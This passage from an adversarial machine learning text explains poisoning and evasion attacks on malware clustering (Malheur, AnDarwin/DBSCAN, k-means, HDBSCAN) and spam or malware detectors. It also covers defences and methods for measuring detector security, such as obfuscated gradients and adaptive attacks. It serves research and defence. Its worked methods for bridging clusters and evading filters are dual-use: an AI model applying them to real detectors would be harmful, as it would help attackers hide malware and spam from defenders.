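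The attacker in this test had to start from an existing malicious program, because analysts might have discarded a harmless one before clustering. He could only add actions, since removing them might have stopped the program from working. A program can't perform half an action, so he also couldn't use ordinary midpoints. He instead copied one of the two programs on either side of a gap and added actions from the other until the copy was about equally far from both.

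For example, suppose one program performs only action A and another performs only action B. Their scaled vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. A program that performs both has the vector (0.71, 0.71) and is 0.77 from each, so it joins them at any cut between 0.77 and 1.41. With more features, the closest available program was sometimes farther from its two neighbours than they were from each other, and then adding it didn't help join them.

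The main dataset contained 3,131 malware samples collected up to August 2009. Biggio and colleagues used half of them to set the cut and attacked the other half. The cut was fixed and the attacker knew it, so bridges merged clusters instead of breaking them up. Malheur found 40 clusters without an attack, five with 2% poisoning samples, and one with 5%. Random additions had no effect.

They also tried an attacker who knew the true malware families and chose the bridges that made the clusters match those families least. This attacker did no better than the one who maximised d_c, so an attacker doesn't need to know which programs belong together.

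On 657 samples from 2013, the attack stopped making progress before all the clusters had merged, because the remaining bridges were too far from their neighbours. Biggio and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of features may have limited the attacker, though the difference was small (78 against 85). The attack still did a lot of damage, with d_c reaching 250. They interpret this as 250 changed pairs, but by their formula it is about 31,000, more than half of all pairs among the 329 samples.

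These results apply to Malheur with its prototype option switched off. That option can save time by clustering a small set of representative programs, called prototypes. The researchers explain that selecting prototypes works like a first round of complete linkage and would have required a substantially different attack. They also altered feature vectors rather than the programs themselves, although an attacker who controls a program can easily make it perform extra actions.

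### Chains of apps

DBSCAN groups samples by density, and a lone point in an empty gap has few neighbours, but an attacker can bridge the gap by supplying the neighbours too. Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015) showed this in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*. Their target was AnDarwin, a tool that had searched 265,000 Android apps for plagiarism. AnDarwin treats a cluster containing apps by more than one author as evidence of copying, so an attacker who merges unrelated clusters causes false accusations. Crussell and Kegelmeyer call this a confidence attack, because the attacker aims to make the tool's owner stop trusting it or waste time on false alarms.

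AnDarwin represents each app as a set of features and measures the similarity of two apps by the Jaccard index, the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Two apps are neighbours if their similarity is at least T. To connect two apps that have the same number of features but share none, the attacker builds a chain of apps, replacing a few features at each step.

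Suppose T = 0.5 and the two apps have the features {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}. The attacker adds two apps with the features {b, c, d} and {c, d, e}. Each neighboring pair in the chain has four distinct features and shares two of them, so each similarity is exactly 0.5.

In general, if each step replaces a fraction x of the features, the similarity between consecutive apps is (1 − x)/(1 + x). Setting this equal to T gives x = (1 − T)/(1 + T), and the number of apps the attacker has to add is

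1/x − 1 = (1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1

DBSCAN also requires a core point to have at least MinPts samples in its neighbourhood. The formula works if MinPts is 2 or 3, because each app in the chain has a neighbour on either side. For larger odd values, the attacker spaces the apps more closely, so that each has k = (MinPts − 1)/2 neighbours on either side. Crussell and Kegelmeyer show in the supplementary material that this amounts to replacing T in the formula with its k-th root. The table gives the number of added apps, rounded up.

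| Similarity threshold T | MinPts = 3 | MinPts = 5 | MinPts = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 17 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 37 | 94 |

The attacker may need up to 2 × MinPts more apps if the ends of the chain aren't already core points. If one app is much larger than the other, the attacker must also add a series of increasingly large apps, but their number grows only with the logarithm of the size ratio.

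Stricter settings therefore make the attack harder, but they also make AnDarwin miss plagiarised apps that have been changed a little. In a test on 273 clusters with 1,394 apps, a few merges made plagiarism detection much less accurate. No chain accidentally joined a third cluster, probably because apps have so many possible features that unrelated apps rarely lie close together.

### Moving one sample

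All these attackers add samples, but Chhabra and colleagues moved five hand-posture recordings to another cluster by altering just one existing sample. They use the term "spill-over samples" for unaltered samples that change cluster.

A small example shows how this can happen with k-means. Suppose the data are 0, 1, 4.5, 4.8, 9 and 10, and the algorithm looks for two clusters. The grouping with the smallest total squared distance to the centroids is {0, 1, 4.5, 4.8} and {9, 10}. If the attacker moves 4.8 to 5.6, the best grouping becomes {0, 1} and {4.5, 5.6, 9, 10}. The sample at 4.5 has changed cluster although nobody touched it. (A single run of k-means could still return the old grouping, depending on where its centres start.)

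The attacker has the data and can see how the defender's algorithm groups them, but doesn't have to know which algorithm it is. He picks the sample in one cluster that is closest to the centroid of the other, then searches for the change to it that maximises d_c, within a limit for each feature. Because d_c changes in jumps, he uses a search method that needs no gradient.

The limits are there to keep the altered sample from looking like an outlier, which the defender might simply remove. Chhabra and colleagues measure how central a sample is with

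1 / (1 + (x − x̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̄))

where x̄ is the mean of a cluster and Σ its covariance matrix. The value is 1 at the mean and falls towards zero far away. They add up the values for all the clusters, and require the altered sample to score higher than the lowest tenth of the data. For data with many features, they calculate the score for each feature separately and use the lowest.

They also proved that spill-over can occur in k-means, even if the attacker has a slightly wrong version of the defender's distance measure. The theorem says that such samples may exist, not that every dataset has them. Its proof also suggests why one sample can usually do only limited damage. If a sample x leaves a cluster with n members and centroid c, the centroid moves by

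‖x − c‖ / (n − 1)

In a cluster of 101 samples, this is 1% of the distance from x to the centroid. Unless the algorithm switches to a completely different grouping, only samples very close to the boundary will move to another cluster.

The attack produced several spill-over samples on every dataset tested, against both k-means and Ward's method. Ward's method builds a dendrogram by merging, at each step, the two clusters that least increase the total squared distance to the centroids. The attack works on only two clusters at a time, and they have to be linearly separable.

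### Genetic search and a faster surrogate

Cinà and colleagues developed a more general attack that also treats the clustering algorithm as a black box. The attacker can submit data and see the resulting clusters, and his own constraints determine which samples he may alter and by how much. He uses a genetic search like the one that evaded PDF detectors, but it evolves patterns of noise and favours those that change the clusters most.

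This noise also fools SVMs and other classifiers. One likely reason is that the gap between two clusters of images often coincides with the boundary between two classes, so an image that moves into the gap becomes harder both to cluster and to classify.

The search needs no bridges or dendrogram, so it can be used against almost any algorithm, but it is slow. For example, 100 generations of 50 patterns each require clustering the whole dataset 5,000 times. *Sonic* (2024) reduces this computation for attacks on HDBSCAN, a version of DBSCAN that builds a hierarchy of clusters at all densities instead of using one fixed radius. HDBSCAN treats a point in a sparse region as farther from its neighbours than it is, which makes a lone bridge less effective.

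The attacker uses a similar algorithm in place of HDBSCAN that can add samples to an existing clustering. This makes the attack much faster, because he clusters the unaltered samples once and then inserts only the altered ones for each pattern of noise. The attack transferred to other clustering algorithms, but complete linkage, Ward's method and average linkage, which uses the mean distance between the members of two clusters, were more resistant. This agrees with the toy example, since all three methods depend on every member of a cluster, not only the nearest one.

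### Defences

In 2013 Biggio and colleagues knew of no countermeasures to attacks on clustering. The results for average linkage and Ward's method support their suggestion that averaging helps against poisoning. However, the chains of apps show that relying on density is not enough if the attacker can add more samples.

The most direct defence against bridging is to find the added points and remove them. Crussell and Kegelmeyer simulated an attack on part of their data, then trained a classifier to recognise the added apps by several measures of how unusual they were. Training on only five simulated merges restored almost all of the accuracy, even when the real attack had merged far more clusters. The classifier worked less well if the defender assumed more merges than there were.

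In these tests, the simulated attacker used the same rule as the real one to choose which clusters to merge. Crussell and Kegelmeyer say a test with different rules would be more realistic, since a defender is unlikely to know the attacker's strategy. Retraining PDF detectors on one attack often failed against another, which suggests that a difference in rules matters. An attacker could also choose bridges that look less unusual, as Chhabra's group did with their altered sample.

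Another approach is to expect attackers near the edges of normal data. In 2018 Wutao Wei, Bowei Xi and Murat Kantarcioglu proposed an adversarial clustering algorithm that divides the feature space into a grid, finds the dense cores of normal data and uses game theory to draw "defensive walls" around them. Samples outside the walls need a closer look, even if an ordinary algorithm would have put them in the normal cluster. The algorithm mainly defends against attack samples placed at the edge of a cluster, not against bridges that merge two clusters.

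Theory has made more progress with convex clustering, which researchers analysed in 2025 as a bilevel problem: the attacker chooses the data in the outer problem, and the algorithm clusters them in the inner one. Convex clustering gives each sample xᵢ a representative uᵢ and minimises

½ Σ ‖xᵢ − uᵢ‖² + λ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖

The second term pulls the representatives together, and samples whose representatives coincide form a cluster. Unlike the k-means problem, this one has only one solution. If the weights wᵢⱼ are fixed, the representatives together move no farther than the data do, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes. This limits an attacker who alters samples, though a tiny movement can still separate two representatives that coincided. The limit disappears if the weights depend on the distances between samples, as they usually do in practice.

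Deep clustering may also be vulnerable to backdoor attacks. Deep contrastive clustering, for example, trains a neural network to give similar outputs for different versions of the same image. In a backdoor attack, someone poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger. Checking how the model groups ordinary images would therefore not reveal the attack.

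Researchers have done far less work on defending clustering algorithms than on defending classifiers, for which designers have tools such as the robust hinge loss and verification. For single linkage with a fixed cut, m points can close a gap of at most (m + 1)h, which is also a guarantee, but only against mergers. Clustering is also harder to defend because analysts have no labels showing what the clusters should have been. They may not notice that anything has gone wrong, and they can't measure a defence by its errors on held-out data.

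## How the security of a detector is measured

The designer of a classifier, unlike an analyst clustering malware, has labels and can count the classifier's errors on held-out data. That count doesn't measure security, because nobody chose the samples to get past the detector, whereas an attacker searches for inputs it gets wrong, however rare they are. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

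### From single attacks to a general procedure

In the mid-2000s, researchers usually measured security by devising one attack and trying it on one detector. Dalvi and colleagues let a spammer add 20 words and counted the messages that got through. Lowd and Meek counted the words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. Wagner and Soto modified a single exploit until one intrusion detector missed it. Tests like these can expose a weakness, but a designer with a different detector can't easily reuse them.

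Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in 2014, combined such tests into the general procedure described earlier. After specifying the attacker, the designer works out what the data would look like under attack. That means deciding what share of the samples is malicious, what share of each class the attacker alters, and how he alters them. To build a test set, a program repeats three steps:

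1. Draw a class, malicious or legitimate.
2. Draw whether the attacker has altered the sample.
3. Pick a sample at random from the matching pool, such as altered spam.

The designer tests the detector on this set, then repeats the test with stronger and stronger attacks. Plotting the results against the strength of the attack gives a security evaluation curve. Its first point, at zero strength, is the result of the ordinary held-out test. Dalvi's group had in effect measured the height of such a curve at an attack strength of 20 words, and Lowd and Meek the strength at which the detection rate fell by half. For a poisoning attack, the designer alters the training set instead, and the horizontal axis shows the share of the data that the attacker controls.

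Simulated attacks are meant to find a detector's weaknesses before attackers do. In the 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues concede that a simulation can't cover unknown or changing attackers, but they expect it to force attackers to work harder to find a new weakness.

### Eight spam filters

In one case study, the designer of a spam filter has to choose between a linear SVM and logistic regression, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. Biggio, Fumera and Roli trained all eight filters on 10,000 emails from the public TREC 2007 collection and tested them on the next 10,000 by date. They assumed a spammer who knew each filter's weights and could add or misspell up to a fixed number of words, starting with those with the largest absolute weights.

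Each filter's score is the area under the curve of its detection rate against its false positive rate, for false positive rates from 0 to 10%. A perfect filter scores 0.1 and random guessing scores 0.005.

Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly, so a designer using only the ordinary test could have picked any of them. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best. All eight scores reached zero once the attacker had changed 30 to 50 words. A score of zero means that the filter misses every spam message even when it is strict enough to block 10% of legitimate mail.

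The ranking is probably more useful than the exact budgets, because the simulated spammer changed feature vectors and could misspell any word. A short advertisement with 30 such changes might attract few buyers. Biggio, Fumera and Roli acknowledge that any such result depends on the data.

### When two curves cross

The table shows two invented spam filters, both with a false positive rate of 1%.

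| Words the spammer may change | Spam detected by filter A | Spam detected by filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 93% |
| 5 | 84% | 89% |
| 10 | 45% | 76% |
| 20 | 8% | 51% |
| 40 | 0% | 12% |

Filter A does better on the ordinary test, but the curves cross somewhere between zero and five changed words, and beyond that point filter B does better. The right choice depends on how many words spammers can change before their messages stop working.

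The choice between A and B also depends on how much of the spam is disguised. The table assumes that every spammer uses the full budget. If a share p of the spam is disguised by changing ten words, A detects 98(1 − p) + 45p percent of all spam and B detects 93(1 − p) + 76p percent. The two rates are equal at p = 5/36, or about 14%. Below that share, A catches more, at least until spammers learn that disguise works.

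The curves of two real detectors crossed in another of the 2014 case studies, which tested poisoning. Biggio and colleagues trained one-class SVMs with an RBF kernel on the byte frequencies of 20,000 normal packets sent to a web server. The attacker added packets with the same byte frequencies as his planned intrusions. Without poisoning, the detector with γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than the one with γ = 0.01. It was already worse when the attacker controlled about 1% of the training data, whereas the detector with γ = 0.01 hardly changed until he controlled more than 30%. A narrow kernel, such as the one with γ = 0.5, puts a separate bump on each training sample, so the detector learns to accept the area around every poisoned packet.

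### Why a curve can look too good

A security evaluation curve shows how well a detector performs against the attack that the designer ran. A better attack with the same budget would lower the curve, so a high curve may only mean that the attack was weak.

Stopping an attack too early can make a detector look more secure than it is. Han and Rubinstein limited their attack on RBF SVMs to 30 steps, although longer attacks succeeded more often. An attacker who can compute 100 steps can nearly always compute 1,000. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate stays the same. If longer attacks might change the image too much, researchers can limit the distance directly.

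Uninformative gradients are harder to notice. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine neural-network defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven appeared robust because an attacker couldn't usefully follow their gradients. Some used operations without a usable derivative, some made random changes to the input or the network, and some used computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded.

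When an operation has no derivative, the attacker runs the real defence but substitutes a smooth approximation of that operation when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, he averages the gradient over many draws. If the computation is long, he rewrites the problem in terms of other variables. These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Four of the seven no longer classified any altered image correctly. An adversarially trained network, which didn't depend on hidden gradients, still classified 47% of altered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

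Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack with one step succeeds more often than one with many.
- An attack without access to the model succeeds more often than one with access.
- The success rate stays below 100% even with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling finds evasions that gradient descent missed.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more success.

The one-feature SVM from the section on gradient descent shows two of them. It flags every sample up to x = 1, and descent from x = −0.5 moves left and fails at any budget. With a budget of 2, the attacker can reach any point from −2.5 to 1.5, so a random point in that range has a one in eight chance of evading the detector. Starting descent from random points works better. About 38% of the allowed starting points lie to the right of the score's peak, and descent from any of these succeeds, so ten random starts give a 99%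 chance of evasion. Carlini's group also recommend random starts and say that ten or more have proved effective.

The last sign appeared in the experiment that hid "3"s among "6"s, where the attack became less effective once the budget exceeded 4. The first two signs need more careful interpretation if the attacker uses a surrogate model. Hsain and colleagues found that one step did more damage than ten, but they computed the gradients on a different model from the one they attacked.

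The third sign also needs adjusting for spam and malware. A spammer who can only add words may be unable to evade a filter however many he adds, as with the toy filter whose score never fell below 1. A curve that levels off can therefore reflect real security. To check, the designer can run the attack again and let it remove words too. If it still fails with an unlimited budget, the attack is faulty.

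Gradient-free attacks, like the one Yadav and colleagues ran, are a more direct check. But they can need more than 100,000 queries per sample, and detectors with random components often defeat them too. Carlini and colleagues therefore also suggest computing attacks on a similar undefended model and testing whether they transfer to the detector.

Even a detector that shows none of the five signs may have misleading gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, which it isn't. Athalye's group had already warned that the list might not cover every case.

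Averaging success rates across attacks can also hide weaknesses. Suppose one attack evades a detector with half of the samples and a second attack evades it with the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds. The evaluator should therefore count a sample as detected only if every attack on it fails.

### Budgets and thresholds

A curve can also be misleading if its horizontal axis doesn't measure the attacker's effort. In the attack on working Android apps, the number of added features didn't measure it. Carlini and colleagues agree that distance doesn't matter for malware, which only has to evade detection and still work. They add that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This inference seems less certain for files than for images. One attack on PDFrate's features looked very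 effective on vectors but had almost no effect once Šrndić and Laskov built real files, although other attacks did work.

The vertical axis depends on the threshold. Suppose nearly all legitimate messages score below −2, and an attack lowers the score of every spam message from 3 to −1. With a threshold of 0, the filter misses all the spam. An evaluator who chooses a new threshold after seeing the altered messages might pick −1.5 and report that the filter caught all of it. But the operator has to set the threshold before the attack, and a spammer who knew it was −1.5 would push the scores below that. The threshold should therefore be set using only legitimate data. The area measure in the spam study meets this condition, but it averages over false positive rates of up to 10%, which is far too high in practice.

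### Attacks designed for the defence

Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks, which take account of how the particular defence works, the most important part of an evaluation. Standard attacks with default settings aren't enough, because they were tuned on earlier models. The evaluator also shouldn't rely on the attack used in training, because the defence may have learned to resist only that one, as happened with retrained PDF detectors.

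The advice had a limited effect. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and got past every one. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

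Their attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only known techniques. In several cases, the earlier attack had minimised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search might have failed. Plain descent had the same fault in Han and Rubinstein's test with ten digits, until they minimised the ratio of the top two scores instead.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. This makes evaluations hard to standardise. A fixed benchmark makes results comparable, but designers can end up tailoring their defences to its attacks. Without automation, the evaluation is also left to people who want the defence to succeed. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the code and the trained model so that others can try to break it.

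All these defences were for neural networks, but Yadav and colleagues followed much of the same advice in their 2026 study of kernel machines. For 388 Fashion-MNIST images that every model classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change that fooled each model. For the median image, kernel logistic regression required a larger change than the adversarially trained networks did. Differences in ordinary accuracy don't affect this comparison, but the attack may have missed smaller changes. The attacks came from research on neural networks, so by the standard of Tramèr's group, the kernel machines haven't yet had a fully adaptive test.

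The 2025 NIST report is a taxonomy that gives evaluators common terms for describing an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It does not set a minimum detection rate for malware or intrusion detectors.

### Old samples, new samples

Tests can overstate a detector's performance even when nobody attacks it. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examines why published Android malware detectors had F₁ scores of up to 0.99 when the problem was evidently not solved. The F₁ score combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged samples that really are malicious. The paper identifies two sources of bias and tests three published detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

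Temporal bias comes from mixing old and new samples. If an evaluator collects apps from several years and splits them at random, the detector trains on some apps that are newer than some of its test apps. The training set may then include samples from a malware family that, in real use, would have appeared only after training. Evaluators can avoid this by training on older apps and testing on newer ones, as the spam study did with emails.

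Spatial bias comes from an unrealistic proportion of malware. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and has a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows how the same detector's F₁ score changes with the test set.

| Share of malware in the test set | Precision | F₁ score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.93 |
| 1% | 49% | 0.65 |

Pendlebury's group released their evaluation method as open-source software. Its extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. It also lets evaluators measure performance over a chosen period, such as the next three months.

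Testing on newer samples measures how well a detector handles ordinary change and whatever real attackers did in that period, but not what an attacker could do to this particular detector. A simulated attack measures that, but the curve may start too high if the evaluator splits the data into training and test sets at random. The evaluator can combine the two methods by altering malware that is newer than the training data.

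These biases are part of a wider problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), by Daniel Arp and colleagues, identifies ten pitfalls that can make a security system look better than it is, and finds them widespread. One is data snooping, in which a detector learns from information it wouldn't have in practice, such as future samples. Another is assuming the wrong kind of attacker. The findings come from 30 papers at leading security conferences, according to *Is there a Trojan!* (2023), a survey of the same pitfalls in intrusion detection for connected devices.

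### Measuring damage to a clustering

For clustering, the vertical axis shows how much the attack changed the grouping, because it can't show an error rate. Biggio and colleagues use a co-membership distance of √(2p), where p is the number of pairs of samples that the attack joined or separated. This distance is easy to interpret within one dataset but not across datasets. In the attack on Malheur, a distance of 250 meant that more than half of all pairs had changed. Among 10,000 samples, the same distance would mean that less than 0.1% of pairs had changed.

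*Sonic* uses adjusted mutual information (AMI), which doesn't grow with the size of the dataset:

AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (max(H, H′) − E[MI])

The mutual information MI measures how much knowing a sample's cluster in one grouping helps predict its cluster in the other. E[MI] is the average MI for random groupings with the same cluster sizes. The entropies H and H′ measure how finely each grouping divides the data, and MI can't exceed either of them. The AMI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

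Algorithms such as DBSCAN and HDBSCAN complicate the comparison because they label some samples as noise instead of assigning them to a cluster. Suppose eight samples form two clusters of four, and an attack turns one whole cluster into noise. If the evaluator gives all noise samples the same label, they count as a cluster, so the two groupings are identical and the AMI is 1, even though the attack has destroyed one of the two clusters. *Sonic* avoids this by giving each noise sample its own label. In the example, MI is then 1 bit, the larger entropy is 2 bits and E[MI] is 0.56 bits, so the AMI falls to 0.31. The co-membership distance has the same problem, since it is 0 with a shared label and 3.5 with separate ones.

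Neither measure shows what kind of damage occurred. Merging two malware families may lower the AMI as much as splitting one family into fragments, but an analyst can still use fragments that each contain only one family, so it helps to report the number of clusters too. The curve has the opposite meaning for an obfuscation attack, where a small distance from the attacker's target grouping means that the attack succeeded.
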